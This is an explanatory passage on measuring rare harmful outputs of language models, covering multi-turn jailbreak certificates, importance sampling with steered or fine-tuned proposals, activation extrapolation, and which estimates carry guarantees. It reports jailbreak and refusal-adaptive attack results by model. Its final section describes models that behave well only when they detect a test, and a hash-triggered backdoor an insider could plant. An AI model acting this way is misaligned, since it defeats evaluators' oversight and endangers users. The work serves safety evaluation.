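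Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extended the method to conversations with several turns. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they wrote 100 less harmful questions related to the goal and linked similar ones in a network. They then drew 50 random sequences of questions from each of four distributions, and GPT-4o judged whether any answer revealed the harmful information. In one distribution the questions were random, and each had a 20% chance of a jailbreak in front of it. In another, the simulated attacker tended to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal. These are the median 95% intervals for cybercrime:

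| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adapting to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The best result in the table, 0 to 7.1%, corresponds to 50 conversations with no harm, so no model could have done better with this sample size. The experiment produced 1,632 intervals, one for each combination of 68 goals, four distributions and six models. At 95% confidence, up to about 80 of them could be wrong.

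### The chosen distribution and the worst prompt

The two columns for gpt-oss-120b don't overlap, even though the model and the harmful goals are the same. A certificate applies to a model and a specific distribution together, and an attacker can use a different distribution.

An attacker can also use a single prompt. A set of 100 questions has about nine billion ordered sequences of five different questions. If one of those sequences always produced harm and the rest never did, the average probability of harm would be about 10^-10, and 50 samples would almost certainly miss the harmful sequence. Chaudhary and colleagues state that their certificates describe average behaviour, since nobody has shown that the prefixes they sample are the worst ones.

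The average probability of harm limits how common bad prompts can be. If the average is at most u, then at most a fraction u/τ of the distribution can have a probability of harm above τ. An upper limit of 7.1% therefore means that at most about 14% of the conversations can be more likely than not to end in harm. This does not determine whether any prompt has a probability of harm above τ.

Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts at random, classify each one using BEAVER's deterministic bounds, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that BEAVER proves risky. The interval's lower end is also a valid lower bound on the share that is truly risky, but its upper end isn't a valid upper bound, because some of the prompts that BEAVER left undecided may be risky too.

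### Making rare harm common

For much smaller probabilities, ordinary samples contain no harmful outputs, so a developer needs another source of information. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. In their version, the model always picks its most probable next token, and the task is to estimate how often a random prompt leads to one chosen target token.

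"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish words. Each kind had 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, measured by running the model on 4.3 billion prompts. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

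Their most successful methods use importance sampling, which draws samples from a different distribution, the proposal, that produces the rare event more often. Suppose the only harmful reply has two tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.001, for a total probability of 10^-6. A proposal that gives each token a probability of 0.5 produces this reply a quarter of the time. To correct for this, the developer counts each occurrence as 10^-6/0.25 = 4 × 10^-6 instead of 1. The average count over all samples is about 0.25 × 4 × 10^-6, which is the correct 10^-6, and 300 samples give a typical error of 10%.

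Wu and Hilton use two sampling methods. The first raises the probability of individual prompt tokens that favour the target, and the second changes a prompt one token at a time. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

Later work fixes the prompt and treats the reply as random, which matches the total-harm question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single test reply can miss. The study gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models with safety training. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable token. With 10,000 random replies per request, it complied at least once for 74% of the requests.

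Their proposal distribution is the same model with a steering vector added to its internal activations, which makes refusals less likely. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate a probability of around 10^-4 from 500 replies. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and excluded requests for which none of those samples was harmful, so the check is weak below about 10^-4. Even a reference value of 0.001 is based on only ten harmful replies, with an interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

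They also had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to break the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful output from Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10^-7 to 0.19 with the worst paraphrase. A tiny probability for one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the probability is also tiny for another prompt with the same meaning.

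*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) builds the proposal distribution by changing the model's weights. Training uses a related signal that is easier to measure, so it needs no examples of the rare event. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of writing a delete command. The paper tests the method on over 300 events with probabilities down to 10^-9, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For GPT-2 events rarer than 10^-7, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the reference value on average. For one family of events between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training.

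Other methods don't use a trained proposal. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) samples from a distribution tilted towards rare texts. In a comparison by Yang, Mittal and colleagues with their own method, this approach found no instances of events with probability below about 10^-5. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but regularly reallocates samples to prefixes that seem more likely to lead to harm.

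### A route that the proposal misses

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average as long as the proposal can write every harmful text that the model can. Any one estimate may still be far off. If r is the share of the proposal's samples that are harmful and N is the number of samples, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

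where D measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different harmful texts. D is zero if it multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor.

In the two-token example, r is 0.25 and D is zero. Now suppose the model can also write a second harmful reply with probability 10^-5, to which the proposal gives a probability of only 10^-7. The true total is 1.1 × 10^-5, but 300 samples will almost certainly miss the second reply, and the estimate will again be about 10^-6. The weights the developer sees will all be identical, so they won't reveal the error. D is now about two million, and the proposal would need about 90 times as many samples as ordinary sampling to reach the same accuracy.

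Yang, Mittal and colleagues limit this danger by penalising proposals that move too far from the original model. They acknowledge that the observed weights cannot be used to certify anything about harmful texts that were never sampled.

### Extrapolating from activations

A search for harmful examples fails if they are too hard to find, so Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any. Their main method of this kind records the model's final activations on 65,536 random prompts and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which yields about 4.3 billion combinations, and counts how many would produce the target token.

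This step assumes that the two parts are independent even at their extremes. If the target requires both to be extreme, and each is extreme in one prompt in 10,000, the method estimates its probability as 10^-8. But if a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million makes both extreme, the true probability is about 100 times the estimate, and the sample will probably not include the phrase.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, this method did worse than importance sampling but better than a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. They measure error as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The error is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

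*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the ranking of methods depends on the error measure. On the same models and prompts, importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which makes Wu and Hilton's measure infinite. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

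They also propose a new method that reaches the rare event in stages. If one in ten of the activations that reach each of nine levels passes it, the probability of passing all nine is 10^-9. At each level, the program discards the activations that fall short and makes varied copies of the rest, using a probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations. The new method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's recombination method in most comparisons that penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. The recombination method did better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tends to overestimate. The new method's errors varied more from token to token.

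The benchmark's reference probabilities are also uncertain. A token with probability 10^-9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%.

The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted distribution. A normal distribution puts about one value in a billion more than six standard deviations above the average. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same spread, puts about three in 10,000 there. Researchers can use samples to distinguish these two distributions, but not two that differ only beyond the most extreme value observed.

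### Harmful probability behind a refusal

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured how much harmful probability remains when a model's most probable reply is a refusal. They adapted Gross and colleagues' truncated tree, keeping at most two next tokens at each of eight steps, and had a language model judge the results. They used 100 harmful requests, first as written and then inside 18 jailbreak templates. All four models refused every plain request when they always chose the most probable token:

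| Model | Harmful probability, plain request | With the worst of 18 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |

If the judge is right, these figures are lower bounds, because they omit an unknown amount of harmful probability outside the tree. Keeping 99% of the probability at every step would leave 92% after eight steps, but the two-token limit can override that rule, and the tree may then cover less. Llama's 0.002 is therefore not evidence that harm is rare. The figures do help find prompts that elicit harmful replies. Across 540 request-template combinations per model, their rank correlation with the share of harmful replies among 100 full samples was between 0.53 and 0.73.

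### Which estimates carry a guarantee

An importance-sampling estimate can support a claim that a model is risky. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true probability of harmful text at most 5% of the time. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a lower limit on that probability with 95% confidence, even if the proposal distribution misses some harmful texts.

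No comparable argument gives a useful upper limit. The developer could draw a fraction α of the samples from the original model, so that the proposal can produce every reply the model can. But a harmful reply that only those samples are likely to reach can still have a probability of about 3/(αn), which is a weaker limit than the 3/n from ordinary sampling.

| Method | Guarantee | What a claim of safety assumes |
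|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | lower and upper limits at the chosen confidence | future use follows the sampled distribution |
| Importance sampling | lower limit at the chosen confidence | the proposal misses no probable harmful text |
| Recombined activations | none | the two parts are independent at their extremes |
| Activations in stages | none | the fitted distribution is right at its extremes |
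| Truncated tree | lower limit, given the judge | discarded tokens rarely lead to harm |

Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds. Angell and colleagues go beyond single prompts and forecast the highest probability of harm among n future prompts. If a share F of test prompts has a probability of harm of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. They fitted their forecasts to 30% of their paraphrases, and the forecasts were accurate on the other 70%. But both sets of paraphrases came from the same source, and an attacker would look for prompts unlike those in the test.

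### Behaviour that someone has hidden

A model might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, which researchers call deceptive alignment. If the test prompts never contain the signs of real use, a sample of any size will show no harm, and the resulting certificate will be correct for the test prompts but won't cover real use. Steered proposals amplify the kinds of harm in the examples used to build them, so they may miss other kinds. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned system could write harmful replies that the judge doesn't recognise.

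Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible prompt some probability, however small. In principle, this could show that no prompt's probability of harm exceeds a threshold τ. If every prompt has probability at least δ, it is enough to show that the average probability of harm is below δ × τ. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, δ is at most 3 × 10^-24 even for five-token prompts, and researchers have checked their estimates only down to probabilities of about 10^-9.

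At such small values, the estimate has to rest on an assumption, and someone who builds the model can deliberately make that assumption false. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows how to find an input with a given 256-bit hash, but treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of 2^-256, or about 10^-77, for the probability that a random input has that hash. If a model misbehaves only when the hash of a five-token prompt equals a stored value, the same reasoning gives 10^-77 again, which suggests that no such prompt exists. But an insider could have chosen a five-token password and stored its hash, which would let them trigger the misbehavior at will. The true probability of misbehavior under the uniform distribution would then be 3 × 10^-24, more than 50 orders of magnitude above the estimate.
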